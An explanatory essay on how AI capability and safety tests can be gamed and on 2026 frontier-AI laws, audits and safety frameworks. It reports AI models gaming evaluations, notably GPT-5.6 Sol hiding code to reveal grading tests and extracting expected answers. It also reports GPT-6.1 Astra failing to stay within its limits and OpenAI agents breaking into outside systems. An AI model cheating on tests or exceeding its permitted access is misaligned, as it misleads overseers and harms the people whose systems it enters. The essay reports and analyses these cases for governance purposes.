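METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

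METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The figures can differ so much because they depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes five attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly once, fails honestly once and cheats three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20 per cent and its horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent and the horizon is above 16 hours. If the tester leaves out the cheating runs, the rate is 50 per cent and the horizon is exactly 16 hours. This last result rests on only two attempts, and METR had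 no honest attempts left for several of its longest tasks.

Here the model, rather than its developer, gamed the test, which is the reward hacking that Wang and Huang analysed in theory. Counting a cheat as a failure is reasonable, since the model didn't do the task, but it may understate what the model could have done without cheating. METR says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and it does not consider any of the three figures robust. No single way of counting cheats always suits the developer, because a long horizon helps to sell a model while a short one makes it look less dangerous.

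### Two coding tests with faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults in open-source software. For each fault, a model writes a repair without seeing the automated tests its repair must pass. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024 by removing defective tasks from an older one. In February 2026 it published an audit of the remaining tasks, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

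Reviewers examined 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and judged 82 of them (59.4 per cent) to be seriously flawed. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. If nobody could pass the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer without it would score 83.6 per cent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 per cent.

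Some models had been trained on material from the test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. When prompted, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced the original repair or details of the task word for word. The tasks come from public code that many developers use to train their models, so this could have happened without any intention to cheat. OpenAI stopped publishing its scores on the test and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

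A second audit led OpenAI to withdraw that recommendation as well. Of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, an automated process with human supervision found 200 broken, and software engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. That is about 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass.

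The first audit was unlikely to find lenient tests because it examined only tasks that a model had often failed. Auditing only failures tends to raise the estimate of what models can do. The second audit found some faults that lowered scores and others that raised them.

OpenAI sells models that these tests rank, so it might gain from discrediting a test. But its audits also cast doubt on its own high scores, and it published its methods. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. The audits are better evidence that coding scores only loosely reflect coding ability than that anyone gamed them.

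### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A safety benchmark typically sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it refuses. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 such tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They found that 81 per cent covered only risks that researchers already understood, often with fixed prompts, and that 79 per cent relied mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

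A developer can train a model to refuse a known list of prompts while reworded versions still get through. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal rate and be useless. Even an honest refusal rate says little about harm until someone combines it with how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. They use the small model Claude 3 Haiku as an example. Two of their printed results don't follow from their own inputs, so the last column here recalculates all four:

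| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per 100,000 conversations | Not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5,930 | 901 |

The model refuses violent requests least often, but it would let through about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones. This count still ignores severity, and one answer about self-harm could do more damage than hundreds of answers in the other categories. The calculation also assumes that real users' requests are worded much like those in the benchmark.

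Allowing more attempts raises a model's score on a coding test but makes it look less safe on a safety test. Suppose a trick for getting round a model's refusals has a 1 per cent chance of working on each try. A tester who tries once per request reports a success rate of 1 per cent, and one who tries 100 times reports about 63 per cent. A developer who wants to look good would therefore allow many attempts on a coding test and few on a safety test. Ulurmak and Kurban found no common safety protocol that developers apply consistently. Companies differ in how many attempts they allow, which attacks they consider and who judges the answers, so their published rates are hard to compare.

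### Hidden questions, fixed harnesses and outside testers

Keeping test questions hidden is the most obvious way to prevent models from seeing the answers in advance. ARC Prize keeps some of its games off the public site, and the benchmark LiveBench draws its questions from recent sources. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately. But a question is no longer hidden once a tester sends it to a model on the developer's servers, unless the developer agrees not to keep it. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find, because outsiders can't inspect hidden questions the way they could inspect the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

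Testing every model in the same harness removes one source of discretion. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, ran many models within a single framework and checked its set-up by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The match is useful evidence that OpenAI's figure didn't depend on an undisclosed trick. Reproducing a score can't correct for broken tasks, though, because both testers used the same ones.

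Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to cap how many variants a developer could test at once, for example at three. LMArena kept private testing, but its September 2025 policy limits the leaderboard to generally available models, which should keep out another entry like Meta's. If LMArena also published the number of variants tested for each score, readers could adjust for the expected boost from luck, which depends only on that number and the noise in the scores.

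Outside testers don't share the developer's interest in a high score, but they often need its cooperation. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

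## Safety thresholds and reports of frontier AI developers

A developer that sells a coding model wants a high score on coding tests. But a high score on a test of whether the same model could help someone build a biological weapon may oblige the developer to add costly safeguards or delay the release. The developer usually runs both kinds of test, and for the second kind it also writes the rules on what it must do after a given score.

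A developer sets out these rules in a document called a frontier safety framework. It names the dangers it will test for, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger, it sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it promises certain safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or stronger protection against theft of the model. The developer tests each new model, or pays someone else to, and its staff interpret the results. Its managers then decide whether the safeguards are good enough and whether to release the model. Banks that use their own risk models must put the results into a formula written by regulators, but a frontier developer also writes the rules for using its results.

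### What the law adds

By late 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed laws that cover these frameworks. Legislators decided which companies the laws apply to, but let the developers set the capability thresholds and supply the test results. The laws differ mainly in who checks those results.

| Law | Applies to models trained with more than | Who checks | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
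| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The EU's AI Office, plus outside evaluators in some cases | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | State officials receive reports, but nobody has to audit them | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | A new state office, without audits | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | An auditor hired by the developer, every year from 2028 | January 2027 |

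The EU's law presumes that a model above its limit poses a "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it write a framework, define their own risk levels and report to the AI Office. The office, which is part of the European Commission, can also demand documents and test models itself.

According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), California's law mainly requires developers to publish a framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state's emergency office their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. An earlier version of the bill also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns,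 according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends California's approach. Because companies have much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials verify their claims. The report concedes that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Until it does, the state mostly has to rely on what companies claim.

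New York's governor signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office that reviews incident reports and charges large developers a share of its costs. The developers can't choose or dismiss the office's staff, which avoids one weakness of the old pollution audits in Gujarat. But the Act does not require the office to repeat a developer's tests.

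Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the first state to require audits. The engrossed bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), which preceded the final Act, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids any payment that depends on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents. It reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the developer's own framework, so a developer that set its thresholds too high could pass every year.

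Illinois caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and New York's limits are the same. For the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, a first fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Both states can punish a developer for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise is riskier than a vague one. New York tries to counter this by requiring developers to describe their procedures "in detail".

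Both laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The ban therefore targets falsification and careless claims, and a developer that picks the most convenient of several reasonable methods probably does not violate it.

### Counting the compute

The limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ refer to compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that, because of these limits, the European and Californian disclosure rules apply mainly to frontier models. The developer counts the operations itself, since it owns the records of its computers.

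A common estimate for the main training run is

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European limit and just below the American ones. If the developer then spends another 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning, or further training for particular tasks, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The state laws count fine-tuning, so they would cover this model.

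A developer can have a large model write training material for a small one, and the definitions in New York and Illinois don't mention the large model's compute in their rules for counting the small one's. The small model could therefore stay below the limit and still inherit much of the large one's ability. Nobody seems to have shown that a developer used this gap in the wording to escape the law. The best-known companies probably train far above either limit, so any bunching just below 10²⁶ would be among smaller firms.

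### Vague thresholds and a rewritten promise

The laws define the danger in terms that require judgement. In New York and Illinois, catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as "expert-level assistance" with a weapon. Each developer has to decide which test results count as a pass or a fail under these terms.

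Developers can also revise their frameworks. New York and Illinois allow this as long as the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Anthropic made the best-known revision in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the pledge no longer applies if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

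One reason Anthropic gave was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

The first reason is serious, but any competitor could use it to justify weakening almost any commitment. A company that drops a promise can report full compliance without being any safer, which is what one would expect from gaming. But Anthropic made the change openly and explained it, so outsiders could judge it. The new condition also depends on Anthropic's estimate of its lead over rivals, which is hard to check, and a lower estimate frees it from the duty to pause.

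### How hard testers try

A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. A framework might require safeguards once a model can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. The model might complete 25 per cent with plain instructions, 45 per cent with better tools and more time, and 60 per cent after the testers retrain it not to refuse. A developer that stops after the second round can truthfully report that the model scored below the threshold.

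Even honest testers have to stop testing at some point, because each round costs money and there is always another tool to try. Uneven effort across tests would be stronger evidence of gaming, for example if OpenAI tested its models for dangerous skills without the memory it wanted them to have for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

Outsiders can rarely make this comparison. New York and Illinois require developers to report summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators, but don't expressly require them to disclose how many attempts the testers made or which tools they used. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

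### Help compared with what?

Developers judge whether a model makes weapons easier to build by estimating its uplift, which is how much more people can do with the model than without it. Like estimates of California's energy savings, estimates of uplift depend on the counterfactual.

In a hypothetical trial, groups of 100 volunteers attempt a difficult but harmless laboratory procedure. Ten succeed with only an internet search, 16 with last year's model and 20 with the new one. The new model doubles the success rate of internet search but improves on last year's model by only a quarter. If developers always compared a new model with the previous one, each release could seem to add little danger while the total danger kept growing.

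The laws in New York and Illinois partly prevent this. They exclude risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form", but only if it comes from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind, so a developer can't excuse a new model's risks by pointing to an earlier model. The wording is less clear about a model that assembles a workable plan from 40 public papers, because each fact was public but the plan may not have existed anywhere in a similar form.

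In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model may help a skilled team considerably without enabling it to create a new kind of weapon. But Anthropic both set the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it. It did publish the less flattering finding, which outsiders can use to challenge its judgment.

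### Measuring a twofold speed-up

Anthropic also tests whether AI has caused a sustained twofold speed-up in the company's research. The concern is that AI could soon improve itself faster than people can check it. Here too, the company has to estimate how fast its research would have gone without AI.

Suppose progress in the past year was 2.5 times the old rate, partly because the company bought more chips and hired more people. If analysts estimate that the extra chips and staff would have multiplied progress by 1.2, AI accounts for a factor of 2.5 ÷ 1.2, or 2.1, and the company has crossed the threshold. If they estimate 1.3, AI accounts for 1.9 and it has not. Nobody could confidently tell 1.2 from 1.3. The word "sustained" also leaves room for judgement, since a company could reasonably wait several months to see whether a fast quarter lasts.

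Figures about individual tasks don't show whether a company has crossed its threshold for the speed of research as a whole. If AI makes coding four times as fast, but researchers spend only half their time on coding, the work as a whole speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4), or 1.6 times. A company could announce the fourfold gain to investors and still truthfully report that it is below its threshold.

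In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made these ratings. They might credit Claude with too much or too little and, as with METR's time horizons, it isn't obvious which error would benefit the company. Independent researchers could check the ratings by scoring a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the models' answers. Even perfect ratings would not measure speed, since Claude might lead a quarter of the work without doing it faster than people would.

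### Results that hurt the developer

OpenAI's record in 2026 differs from that of a developer that simply gamed its thresholds, which would keep finding its models just safe enough to release. In February it treated one of its coding models as "High" for cyberattack ability as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", a higher level, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level. It released the model that month but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

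Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In the company's own tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. OpenAI could have tested less or called the result good enough, and few people outside the company would have known.

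Self-interest may well have played a part. Customers can take a Critical rating as a sign of how powerful a model is. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and another incident after a release would have hurt the company far more than a delay. These motives would still have given it a reason to test honestly. A larger limitation of this example is that only admitted failures attract attention. If a developer quietly judged a borderline model to be below a threshold, the public would have no comparable announcement to examine.

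Disclosure has been weaker after some incidents. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government released the recommendations of a review of how OpenAI's agents had got into a government health website. It called the disclosure of the incident inadequate, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). That month California's attorney general sued to hold OpenAI responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, which is different from accusing the company of reporting a false test result.

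American state law might not require a developer to report an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers but injures nobody. New York and Illinois define four kinds of critical safety incident, and such a break-in could fall outside all of them. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies.

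The documented conduct consists of a weakened promise, ratings by the company's own models, at least one disclosure that a government found inadequate, and several costly decisions in favour of caution. Developers could stay below a safety threshold by testing half-heartedly, choosing a convenient comparison group or counting compute creatively. No public evidence seems to show that a frontier developer has done so, still less that one has falsified a result. Outsiders have had so little access that the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring.

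### Proposals for independent audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for auditors to verify developers' claims using non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its security and how its managers make decisions. They would also choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company selected.

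The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. At the second, auditors see more and take less on trust, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. Brundage and colleagues say that the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, so no audit available today can do this. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and might gain from the extra business, but acknowledging this limit does little to promote audits.

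Two California laws from September 2026 require auditors of compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 2029 and let the state give some of them a higher credential, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An executive order later moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, but having one can reduce a developer's legal liability. Developers therefore have a reason to hire auditors and to prefer lenient ones.

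In November a panel of experts convened by the governor proposed going much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, and that developers would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. This would change who chooses the metric, which none of the American laws has done so far. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further recommendations:

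- The state would license auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence.
- The state would consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting the companies hire them.
- Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days.
- Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI research.

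Licensed auditors would also have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The proposals need legislation. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reports and emergency shutdowns, but his statement, as CalMatters quotes it, did not mention audits. The Gujarat test combined assigned auditors with other changes, so assignment alone may achieve less.

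Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal law that Anthropic has circulated. Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Only the department could try to stop a model. It would have to ask a federal judge, and could do so only if the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic is therefore asking for a check on itself while helping to decide how strong the check will be. The draft is early, and Congress has several rival proposals to consider.

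Australia also plans to require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, under a new regulator. Its government has not yet published a draft law or said which companies the law would cover.

### Cost, secrecy and dependence

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is under 0.1 per cent of yearly revenue for any company with the full set of duties, but a large sum for a non-profit investigator. OpenAI provided the access free, so METR depended on the company it was investigating for an expensive tool. That tool was a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

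Secrecy is a stronger objection to audits than cost. A full audit report might help a rival copy a model or show a criminal how to get round its safeguards. The Illinois bill lets a developer ban note-taking and require auditors to read documents on its premises. The public and state officials get a redacted report. The developer makes the redactions and has to describe and justify them, but officials must judge whether they were necessary without seeing what was removed. If auditors gave regulators the full report, as the California panel proposes, officials could check the redactions, but more people would hold the secrets.

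Auditors also have reasons to keep developers happy. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that they can keep working together. The Illinois rule against payment by results doesn't remove this pressure, because the developer still decides whom to hire next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also recommend urgently looking for ways to pay auditors without depending on the company.

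The field is small, and people move between organizations within it. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and one of the paper's advisers has joined OpenAI. California bars auditors from assigning anyone to an audit who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible for the same subject at the audited company. The published summary of the law lists no similar restriction on auditors later taking jobs at companies they audited. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for moves in both directions.

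Some critics prefer to rely on disclosure for now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency should come first because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A state test could become obsolete, as two coding benchmarks did. But a developer could also disclose results from an obsolete test, and readers may have no way of knowing that it is obsolete.

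Audits can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. They suggest that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change, with a new review after every major release or serious incident. Illinois requires only one audit a year, so a developer could release several models between audits.
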